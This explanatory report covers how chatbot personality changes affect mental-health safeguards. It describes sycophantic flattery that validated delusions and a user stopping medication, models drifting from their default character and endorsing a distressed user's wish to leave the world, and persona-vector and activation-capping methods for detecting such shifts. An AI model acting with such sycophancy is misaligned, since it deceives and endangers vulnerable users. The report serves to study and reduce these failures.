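# Mental-health safeguards in chatbots when their personality changes: how companies test, adjust and verify

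## Chatbot personality and the users at risk

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude converse in ordinary language using a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue a piece of writing plausibly. The developer then trains the model further to be useful in conversation. People ask chatbots about homework and taxes, and many also talk to them about their troubles. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which between 24 and 48.7 percent of users turned to such models for their mental health.

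Mental-health safeguards are the training, instructions, product features and tests a company uses to try to keep its chatbot from making things worse for someone who is suicidal, delusional or dependent on it. Companies also change how their chatbots sound, several times a year in ChatGPT's case. Because both kinds of work affect the same system, a safeguard that worked in one version may fail in the next, even if nobody meant to change it.

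A chatbot's personality is its stable tone and manner, such as how warm, flattering, blunt or cautious it is by default. The term does not imply that the chatbot has an inner life. The most important trait for safety is sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true or good for them.

### Where the personality comes from

Most of a chatbot's personality comes from post-training, the stage after a model has learned from bulk text. Beforehand, the model can continue a text in almost any voice. The company narrows that range with sample answers and a reward signal, which scores answers and makes the kinds that score well more likely. Post-training also shapes how the model responds to users in crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update for which clinicians wrote ideal replies to mental-health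 prompts and rated replies from different models. The company also trained the model using detailed guides to wanted and unwanted behavior.

Rewriting the system prompt is a much simpler way to change a chatbot's personality because it requires no retraining. The prompt consists of standing instructions that the company places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a "Personality System Prompt Update" on 22 January 2026 made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and more ready to adapt its tone, without changing the model's name.

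Users also adjust the chatbot's personality themselves. ChatGPT's settings let them choose a base style, control traits such as warmth and emoji use, and write custom instructions. In July 2026, the limit on these instructions rose from 1,500 to 5,000 characters on most paid plans (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*). How closely the model follows these preferences again depends on its training. Citing OpenAI's safety documentation, Schock (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* that GPT-6.2 keeps closer to the company's defaults than its predecessor did, even where users are allowed to override them.

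The last influence is memory. ChatGPT can draw on a user's past conversations, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) promoted the new model as making better use of them. This could help or harm a person in distress. Johannes Heidecke, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, told the newsletter Platformer in *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* that context from earlier chats might let a model make better decisions about someone who is struggling. However, the literature review *The Parallel Consultation* describes a proposed "amplification spiral", in which a chatbot picks up a user's language, tailors its answers ever more closely and agrees too readily, until it is helping to build the user's delusion. Because of memory, two people using the same model may meet rather different personalities, and a test on an account with no chat history does not exactly reproduce either one.

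### Why an update reaches everyone

A chatbot of this kind runs on the company's servers, so users cannot keep last month's version by declining to upgrade. Most of them also use ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI called its Instant model "the daily driver for hundreds of millions of people". Companies often release new versions over several days, or to paying customers first. Even so, a change in manner that would take years to spread among human counselors can reach all of a chatbot's users within a week or so.

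Users get uneven notice when a chatbot changes. According to the trade magazine CIO&Leader's *ChatGPT just replaced GPT-5.3 with GPT-5.5*, users got no pop-up alert or countdown when GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant as the default in May 2026. OpenAI publishes release notes, but they can lack detail. In August 2024 the company announced a version of GPT-4o that users tended to prefer, and admitted that it could not yet say exactly how the answers differed.

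Companies usually warn users before removing a model altogether. OpenAI gave users 90 days' notice before retiring its o3 model, and in August 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal of GPT-4o, as reported in VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. Even with notice, the model can change in the middle of a conversation. After OpenAI withdrew the GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, existing chats with them continued automatically on newer models. Someone who had confided in one chatbot for weeks would still see the old messages, but the next reply would have a different manner.

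### Three risks

OpenAI groups the risks to vulnerable users into three categories. It estimates that a small fraction of one percent of users show signs of each in a given week, and some show signs of more than one. The exchanges below are invented.

Users at risk of suicide or self-harm may state their intent explicitly or give indirect signals, which are harder to catch. For example, a man might ask for help with a resignation letter and add that the wording hardly matters, since nobody will have to deal with him after Sunday. It would be a mistake for the chatbot to polish the letter and congratulate him on his fresh start. Before returning to the letter, it should say, "What you said about Sunday worries me. Are you thinking about killing yourself?" It should also give him the number of a crisis line and ask who could be with him tonight.

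OpenAI tests how its models respond to users who show signs of psychosis or mania, and to users who have isolated delusions but no other symptoms. A delusion is a false belief held firmly against the evidence. Delusions are common in psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality. Mania is a state of abnormally high energy, often with little sleep, racing thoughts and reckless plans. Suppose a woman writes that she has not slept for three nights, that the number plates in her street spell out a message to her, and that she is about to spend her savings as it instructs. "You're noticing a pattern that most people are too closed off to see" is a bad answer, and offering to decode the plates is worse. A good answer takes her alarm seriously without agreeing with the belief. It tells her plainly that the plates carry no message for her and that three nights without sleep are a reason to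 speak to a doctor today, and it asks her not to spend her savings.

OpenAI distinguishes healthy use of a chatbot from emotional reliance, where a user shows signs of exclusive attachment to it at the expense of relationships, obligations or wellbeing. Enjoying the conversation does not count as reliance. For example, a student might mention that he has stopped going to his friends' weekly dinner because the chatbot understands him better. A bad answer would be "I'll always be here, and I'll never judge you the way they do." A good one might be "I'm glad these talks help. What has been hard about the dinners?" The chatbot could then offer to help him write to one of the friends.

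People do not always agree on what makes a good answer. OpenAI published a sample reply to a user who prefers talking to AI. Most of it encourages human company, but it ends by asking what makes conversations with the chatbot feel easier or better than talking to people. Platformer objected that this question invites a compliment from a user whose dependence the company hopes to reduce. The bad answers above are all friendly, so a reader who judged them on tone alone might well prefer them.

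OpenAI's standard safety tests covered suicide and self-harm first, and the company added the other two categories in October 2025. That month it also extended its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, to cover delusions, mania and respect for a user's ties to other people.

### Do chatbots cause the harm?

At the end of 2026, nobody can say with confidence how often chatbots make healthy people mentally ill, as opposed to being used by people who are already ill. The better evidence is about psychosis and comes mainly from hospital records.

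The most informative study is *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched for AI-related keywords in the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read the remaining notes by hand. For 28 patients, or 0.013 percent of the total, the notes described chatbot use that had worsened psychosis. Another 17 had used AI in neutral ways, such as for recipes, and a further 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot.

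The researchers sorted the 28 cases by the chatbot's role. In 18 it was an "amplifier", which worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. In six it had become the object of the delusion. Only three cases fitted the "catalyst" type, in which the chatbot brings on new symptoms in someone previously healthy. This seems to point fairly clearly to prior illness, and 24 of the 28 had previously been in outpatient psychiatric treatment. However, 17 of them, about 61 percent, were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18 percent of the neutral users and 29 percent of those with delusions about AI. The typical case therefore seems to be a person with earlier psychiatric problems whose psychosis is just beginning. Bergson and colleagues suggest that this early phase may leave people particularly vulnerable to harm.

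The study covers few cases at a single site. It counts only what clinicians asked about and wrote down, so 0.013 percent is probably too low, and doctors may take a fuller history at a first episode than at a fifth. The categories have not been clinically validated. Twenty-four of the 28 cases entered the notes after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model with a documented sycophancy problem. This timing does not show that the model's personality was responsible, because far more people were using chatbots by then and the notes named ChatGPT in only 15 cases. The researchers also say that their design cannot establish causation.

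In the Danish study *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the clinical notes of a large psychiatric service and found 38 patients whose chatbot use looked potentially harmful. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, the service's records covered nearly 54,000 patients, and the main problem was worsened delusions. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who had raised the possibility of such cases in 2023, told Aarhus University that he thinks enough is now known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. His data are consistent with that view, but they provide little evidence about healthy people because everyone in the study was already a psychiatric patient.

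Single cases show how a chatbot might do harm, but seldom that it was the decisive cause. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, had excerpts of a man in his thirties talking with a chatbot that appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. Drugs had triggered the episode, so the chatbot was at most one cause among several. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism that would fit this case, in which a vulnerable person heavily uses a chatbot that flatters and invents facts. The process may be slow. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift toward delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point. Researchers disagree about whether this can happen to someone with no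 prior vulnerability, as Hamilton Morrin, the second author of the case report, acknowledged in a review quoted in BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?*.

The evidence on cause is even weaker for the other two risks. Of the 119 papers that Diel and colleagues reviewed, 36 dealt with dependence on AI. They link problematic use with symptoms of poor mental health, but loneliness or depression may just as easily be a cause of chatbot use as a result of it. Much of the public discussion of chatbots and suicide rests on press reports and on lawsuits whose allegations no court had resolved when the review appeared.

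Studies that follow people over time and include their chat logs could separate these possibilities, and Bergson and colleagues call for such studies. Companies don't need to wait for the results before they act. If the amplifier pattern is the most common one, most of the people at risk were unwell before they used the chatbot, but its replies can still make them worse. OpenAI conceded part of this in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), which acknowledged instances where GPT-4o failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

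### ChatGPT's default model, April 2025 to November 2026

"Instant" is the quick version that answers most everyday questions, and "Thinking" is a slower one that reasons first. From GPT-5.6 on, Sol is the larger model for paid plans and Luna is the smaller, cheaper one. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's two sets of release notes. According to those notes and Moon (2026), in *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*, GPT-6 Luna became available to users of the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan on 8 October 2026. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* still listed GPT-5.6 Luna for those users in late October.

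- 25 April 2025: OpenAI updates GPT-4o, then reverses the update on 29 April because of sycophancy.
- August 2025: GPT-5 becomes the default, a change that OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* also records.
- 3 October 2025: a new GPT-5 Instant responds better to distress; OpenAI compares it with the version of 15 August.
- November 2025: GPT-5.1 follows, in Instant and Thinking versions.
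- 11 December 2025: GPT-5.2 follows, by the date of OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025).
- 22 January 2026: a new system prompt makes GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.
- 10 February 2026: GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more measured in tone.
- 3 March 2026: GPT-5.3 Instant arrives, with fewer caveats and dead ends.
- 16 March 2026: OpenAI cuts back teaser-style phrases in GPT-5.3 Instant.
- 5 May 2026: GPT-5.5 Instant becomes the default for everyone.
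- 28 May 2026: GPT-5.5 Instant gets a more natural style, with fewer overlong answers.
- 6 August 2026: Plus and Pro users get an updated GPT-5.6 Sol; GPT-5.6 Luna becomes the Free and Go default that week.
- 7 October 2026: GPT-6 Sol starts to reach paid plans, with GPT-6 Luna announced for Free and Go.
- 23 November 2026: paid plans start to get GPT-6.2 Sol in a version tuned for chat, as Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*, reports; Free and Go do not.

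## Why a change of personality affects safety

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that the update was meant to make the default personality feel "more intuitive and effective". Within four days, the company had withdrawn it. Few changes to a chatbot's personality are as well documented publicly, because OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong and reporters later interviewed people who had worked there at the time.

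Much of the new model's flattery was silly, but some of it was dangerous. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects reports from users, including one who told ChatGPT about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Such a chatbot would probably encourage a sleepless woman who sees messages in number plates to go ahead and spend her savings.

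### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI's engineers usually test many small adjustments separately and then combine them in a single model. This time the adjustments included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and one of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

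Offline evaluations of the combined model generally looked good. Safety evaluations dealt mainly with malicious users, although they also covered questions about suicide and health. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Some experienced staff who had spent time talking with the model, a practice that OpenAI calls "vibe checks", said that it felt slightly off. However, nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy either. OpenAI had researchers working on mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company launched the model because users had liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

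Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times, describe the internal argument over the update. Engineers had built many versions and narrowed them down to a handful. The one that did best in A/B tests was called HH internally. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, and by then the return rate had become an important measure at the company. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the metrics and chose HH.

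OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but the employees described a team that had a name for the problem and a place to discuss it. Both accounts could be true if the team's discussion never entered the formal review. Either way, people had warned the company, but it had no measurement of sycophancy to compare with the A/B results, although Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

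The A/B test was also unlikely to detect the fault. It measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the new reward signal had already trained the model on thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to win approval without giving better answers would probably score well on such a test.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Willison (2025) published both versions of the prompt, which show that OpenAI replaced an instruction to "match the user’s vibe" with instructions to "Engage warmly yet honestly" and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison at first thought the old instruction had caused the problem. OpenAI later said that it had not, and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround. The fault lay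 in the training, so the lasting fix was to bring back an earlier model.

The earlier version that OpenAI restored also had problems, although the company described its behavior as "more balanced". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this version dated from late March, was known internally as GG, and was among the updates Altman meant when he wrote that "the last couple of" them had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in math, science and coding. In March, some weeks before the April update, HH, was released, Altman had also received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. The April update therefore seems to have worsened an existing tendency, and the rollback reversed only the latest part of it.

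OpenAI promised to treat personality and other behavior as grounds for blocking a launch. Georgetown Law pointed out that by the end of July 2025, OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

### A small weight that reverses the result

Changes that are harmless individually can add up to a harmful one. Suppose a user writes, "I stopped my medication last week and I've never felt so awake." During training, the model produces two answers. In the careful one, it warns that stopping suddenly can be risky and that feeling unusually awake may be a warning sign, and it tells the user to call the prescriber today. In the flattering one, it congratulates the user on taking back control.

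Let P be an answer's score from the primary reward signal and U its score for user approval, both from 0 to 1. If w is the share of the total weight that goes to approval, the reward is

R = (1 − w) × P + w × U

The careful answer has P = 0.80 and U = 0.40. The flattering answer has P = 0.70 and U = 0.90. Its P is that high because it is fluent, on topic and breaks no explicit rule.

| Weight on approval (w) | Careful answer | Flattering answer | Higher reward |
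|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.700 | Careful |
| 0.06 | 0.776 | 0.712 | Careful |
| 0.12 | 0.752 | 0.724 | Careful |
| 0.18 | 0.728 | 0.736 | Flattering |

The flattering answer scores higher than the careful one once w, the weight on approval, passes one sixth, which is the gap in P (0.10) divided by the sum of the gaps in P and U (0.60). If three teams each made a change that moved 0.06 of the weight to approval, each team would test its own change, find that the careful answer still scored higher, and report no harm. Together, the three changes would raise w to 0.18, and training would start to favor flattery. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and its signals may not combine this simply.

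The same arithmetic may also explain why the offline evaluations looked good. On a tax question, the correct answer usually pleases the user more as well, so extra weight on approval does no harm. In an explicit crisis, the primary signal may score a good answer much higher than a bad one. If the gap in P were 0.60 instead of 0.10, w would have to exceed about 0.55 before the bad answer scored higher overall. A model could therefore keep passing tests on openly stated suicidal intent while responding worse to people whose delusions or reckless plans sound like good news.

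### Training a model to be warmer

The April update changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether a friendlier tone does harm by itself. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tried to isolate the effect of tone in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations with people in a warmer style, while keeping each reply's meaning and facts. They then trained five existing models on the rewritten conversations. The models ranged from Llama-8b, a small model that anyone can download, to GPT-4o. A language-based warmth score rose steeply during the first two passes through the data, and human raters also found the new models' answers warmer.

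The researchers compared each warm model with its original on questions with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4 and 35 percent wrong, depending on the task. Warm training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was largest for medicine, at 8.6 points, and smallest for general knowledge, at 4.9.

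Next, they added a personal remark to each question. When the user expressed sadness, the gap in error rates between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and when the user showed deference to the model, the gap shrank to 5.24 points. In another test, the user also stated a false belief. The warm models' error rate was then 11 points higher than the originals', or 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion. In the researchers' illustration, a user who is feeling down says that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

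These results matter for mental-health safeguards because the models did worst when a user was both sad and mistaken. But none of the questions involved a person in crisis. The researchers chose factual tasks because the answers could be marked right or wrong, and they found only early evidence of the same pattern in personal advice. They also acknowledge that companies may use more sophisticated training than theirs, and that messages combining emotion, disclosure and a factual question may be rare in practice.

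A company that ran only ordinary tests would have missed most of the damage. Warm and original models scored about the same on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the warm Llama-8b scored 8.6 points lower on knowledge. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates.

Any further training can disturb a model, whatever tone it teaches, so the researchers ran a control. They trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Error rates after this "cold" training ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 percent of the test conditions. Asking for warmth in the system prompt, without retraining, also tended to lower accuracy, but the effect was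 smaller and less consistent.

### Is it the warmth or the training?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that the experiment lacked the most obvious control, training on the same conversations in their original tone. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same public source and trained three small models on several versions of it. One version kept ChatGPT's original replies, and another used replies rewritten with the earlier study's instructions for warmth. Training on the original replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones, and sometimes more.

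The researchers blame a mismatch between the training material, which was long general chats, and the tests, which were mostly single questions. To check this, they assembled 4,803 examples that resembled the test tasks. They again made a warm version, and also an "adaptive" one whose tone depended on the subject: direct for math, firm when a user pressed for agreement, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support.

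The table gives scores on two of their eleven tests, from 0 to 1, where higher is better. "Truthfulness" measures how well a model resists common misconceptions. "Honesty" reflects whether a model under pressure contradicts the belief it states when not under pressure, and whether that belief is true.

| Model and test | Before training | General chats, original tone | General chats, warm | Matched tasks, warm | Matched tasks, adaptive |
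|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, truthfulness | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek, truthfulness | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Llama, honesty | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen, honesty | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek, honesty | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The truthfulness scores support the critique well. Training on general chats lowered them in either tone, and warm training on matched tasks hardly changed them. The honesty scores fit it less well. On matched tasks, uniformly warm training lowered honesty in all three models, and adaptive training on the same questions left every model more honest than warm training did. The test has only 125 questions, so the smaller differences could be chance. There was also no original-tone control for the matched tasks, and the adaptive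 version taught firmness as well as withholding warmth. Still, the warm models kept their knowledge but became less likely to stand by it under pressure, which is roughly what Ibrahim and colleagues would predict.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Shi and colleagues worked with models of about eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on larger models, and had noticed that the smallest model seemed more prone to general damage. The new study also used about ten times as many conversations. Small models may well lose accuracy from almost any further training, while tone matters more in larger ones. But at any model size, the cold control could hide harm from further training if a terse style does enough good to offset it. Training the larger models on the original replies would settle this.

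A second dispute is about what "warmth" meant in these experiments. An earlier version of the Oxford study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the full rewriting instructions. Warm replies had to sound like the user's "closest and most supportive friend" and include reassurance, encouragement and validation of the user's feelings. Cold replies had to leave these out. A model trained on the warm replies learns to reassure people whether or not their situation is reassuring, which is partway to sycophancy. The study is therefore better evidence against constant validation than against kindness. The experiment may still be realistic, because a company that wants a friendlier chatbot could easily write similar instructions.

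Prompts that change a chatbot's personality also appear to affect its accuracy. With GPT-4o-mini, Shi and colleagues found that an instruction to be warm at all times cut the share of correct answers on general-knowledge questions from 73 to 62 percent. An instruction to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts scored best of the eight prompts they tried. Results for the small Llama model were erratic. The always-warm prompt raised its math score from 0.39 to 0.65, perhaps because the longer instructions helped it reason, but halved its score on medical reasoning.

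Emotional messages improved some answers and worsened others. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to 1,664 test questions. Honesty rose in all six of the models and training versions they tried, but medical reasoning fell in five. It fell most in the untrained Llama model, which sometimes pointed users to crisis services without answering their medical question. A company that checked only for excessive agreement would miss this over-intervention.

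The evidence so far suggests that training a model to validate people in every context makes it more likely to go along with a false belief, and that some of the measured damage comes from retraining of any kind. It does not show that a warm tone must make a model less truthful. Companies still have to repeat their safety tests after a change intended only for tone, because the retraining may have altered something else.

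### Persona vectors and character drift

The experiments described so far compare what models write, but other researchers have looked for personality inside the network. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how Anthropic's persona vectors, published in 2025, use these numbers to track a trait. Given a plain description of a trait such as sycophancy, an automated procedure collects answers that show the trait and answers that do not. It then subtracts the average activations of the second group from those of the first, which gives a direction that corresponds to the trait. Adding this direction to the model's activations strengthens the trait in its answers, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

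*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original study showed persona vectors can also detect shifts in character caused by further training. In principle, a company could make its chatbot friendlier and then use these vectors to check whether it had also become more sycophantic, even if no test question revealed the change.

Lu and colleagues applied the idea to a model's whole character. They had three openly available models play 275 roles, from reviewer and consultant to ghost and bard, and recorded the activations for each. They subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the model's normal manner to get an "assistant axis", a scale that measures how close a model is to its usual helpful character at any moment.

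The researchers then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four subjects, with another AI model playing the user. The models stayed close to their usual character during coding and writing help. They drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI, although nobody had tried to trick them or asked them to play a part. All three tested models showed this pattern with each of the three AI models that played the user. The messages that caused drift included disclosures of emotional vulnerability and demands that the model reflect on its own inner workings.

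A model's position after each reply depended strongly on the user's latest message, which accounted for between 53 and 77 percent of the variation, so drift does not seem to build up on its own. In one example, a model that had taken on a criminal role returned to its usual character after a few practical how-to questions. Someone in distress is unlikely to ask such questions. If every message is about grief or a secret revelation, the model may stay away from its default for the whole conversation.

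Models were more likely to do harm when they moved away from their default personality. The researchers assigned the Qwen model various roles and then asked it harmful questions. It complied more often the further a role had moved it from the assistant end of the scale, though the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). It very rarely complied near the assistant end. The type of role also mattered, since a demon behaved worse than an angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

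Individual conversations show how this might affect a vulnerable user. In one, the simulated user became convinced they were uncovering a new kind of AI mind and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen, by then far from its usual character, replied, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real". In another, a user who had grown attached to Llama spoke of leaving the world behind, and the model endorsed the wish instead of treating it as an emergency.

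To test whether the drift was responsible, the researchers replayed the same user messages while holding the model near its default, a technique they call activation capping. If h is the model's activation, v the assistant axis and τ a minimum position on it, the rule is

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's current position. The rule moves it back up only when it falls below the minimum. With the cap, Qwen no longer reinforced the delusion, and Llama recognized signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. On a separate set of role-play prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, capping reduced those answers by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

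The replays are the best evidence that drift causes bad answers to people in distress, but they cover only a few selected conversations. The larger experiment on harm used assigned roles, not distressed users. The models tested were well below the most capable ones, and every user in the drift experiment was simulated. Still, the findings fit clinical descriptions of people who move toward a crisis over days or weeks. They also suggest that the personality a company chooses and tests may not be the one a distressed user encounters twenty messages later.

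### Warm without being sycophantic

People seem to distinguish warmth from sycophancy, so a company may be able to reduce a chatbot's sycophancy without making it less warm. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated replies at five levels, from critical to extremely sycophantic. They judged replies more sycophantic the more they flattered. Critical replies seemed the least warm, but beyond a certain point extra validation did not make a reply seem warmer. The exception was conflict in personal relationships, where the most sycophantic replies seemed warmer again. This is worrying because a user who is withdrawing from friends or family may well describe the situation as a conflict.

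In Shi and colleagues' study, adaptive training made the small Llama model less sycophantic, although the model still gave the sycophantic answer about 90 percent of the time on a forced-choice test. Uniformly warm training, however, produced higher empathy scores than adaptive training in 17 of 18 comparisons, so a company that judged its models on empathy alone would pick the uniformly warm one.

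*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 500 scenarios in which a simulated user pressures the chatbot over five messages, for example by asking it to take their side in a quarrel. A grader gave each conversation one score for sycophancy, such as giving way without new evidence or praising beyond what the facts support. A second score covered whether the chatbot acknowledged what the user had shared, without exaggerating it or overriding the user's choices. A reply such as "That sounds exhausting, and I still don't think your colleague did it on purpose" passes on both scores.

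With an ordinary system prompt, the models were often sycophantic and rarely cold. Sycophancy failures ranged from 26.2 percent of the relevant scenarios for Grok 4.6 to 64.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Seven of the eight models failed to acknowledge the user properly in at most 5.5 percent of the relevant scenarios, but Grok 4.6 failed in 26.4 percent. Of the sycophancy failures that the grader cited, 94 percent came after the first reply.

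When the models were then told to put accuracy first, sycophancy fell sharply in all eight, to 7.4 percent for Gemini and from 27.4 to 3.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra. But the models also became colder. Gemini failed to acknowledge users properly in 41.8 percent of the relevant scenarios, up from 5.5 percent, and GPT-5.6-Sol in 25.5 percent, up from 0.9 percent. About half of the new failures were severe. Coldness is also a safety problem for users in distress, because someone who discloses something painful and gets a lecture may not disclose anything again.

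A third prompt kept the rules about holding a position under pressure and added instructions to recognize what the user had shared and respond with proportionate warmth. The researchers tried it on four models.

| Model | Sycophancy, ordinary prompt | Sycophancy, balanced prompt | Sycophancy, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% | 3.1% |

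With the balanced prompt, each of the four models failed to acknowledge the user properly in at most two of 110 scenarios. GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the other two models, also cut their sycophancy by about half or more. So changing only a model's instructions can make it much less sycophantic while keeping it warm. The accuracy prompt still reduced sycophancy more, so some tension remains between staying warm and avoiding sycophancy.

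Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the balanced prompt by hand against their own scoring rules and present it as a demonstration of what is possible rather than a recommended fix. Their scenarios come from everyday life, including health and family matters, and each conversation ends after five replies. It is still unknown whether the balance would hold for someone with a fixed delusion, over weeks of conversation and with memory switched on.

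## Defining a good response to a person in distress

Pulipaka and colleagues had to write down what counts as a sycophantic reply before they could count any. A company that wants to know how its chatbot treats people in distress needs a similar written standard for good responses. Without one, two testers can reach opposite verdicts on the same reply, and nobody can show that either is wrong. The OpenAI staff who found the April 2025 model slightly off had no agreed standard to compare it with. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that OpenAI has since built to measure how well models follow its written rules, the Model Spec.

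### OpenAI's five steps

OpenAI follows a five-step process for sensitive conversations. First, it defines the problem by mapping the kinds of harm that could occur. Second, it begins to measure them with tests, data from real conversations and user research. Third, it reviews its definitions and policies with outside mental-health and safety experts. Fourth, it tries to reduce the risks by training the model further and changing the product. Fifth, it keeps measuring to check that the changes worked, and revises them if they did not.

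When outside experts review the definitions only after measurement has begun, the first numbers depend on the company's own idea of harm. If the experts then change a definition, the earlier numbers become less useful as a baseline. OpenAI warns that, for this kind of reason, its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones.

OpenAI puts the definitions in detailed guides it calls taxonomies, which describe the features of a type of sensitive conversation and set out ideal and undesired answers. For its mental-health taxonomy, OpenAI started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. It believed its work on suicide already dealt with the most acute form of depression.

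OpenAI uses the taxonomies both to train the model and to score it, so a rising score shows only that the model follows them more closely. If a taxonomy is wrong about something, the model will learn the mistake and its score will still rise. OpenAI's announcement describes the taxonomies but doesn't reproduce them, so outsiders have to judge them from the sample replies and the Model Spec.

### The rules in the Model Spec

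OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives each rule a level of authority. These levels are part of what *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the chain of command, which determines which instructions apply when those of OpenAI, developers and users conflict. In the October 2025 version, the bans on encouraging self-harm, delusions or mania and on undermining a user's relationships are "root" rules, which no developer or user can override. The guidance on supportive conversation about mental health ranks lower, and explicit instructions can change it. A user who asks for a blunt personality may therefore get less gentle responses than the guidance prescribes, but the chatbot should still not encourage a delusion.

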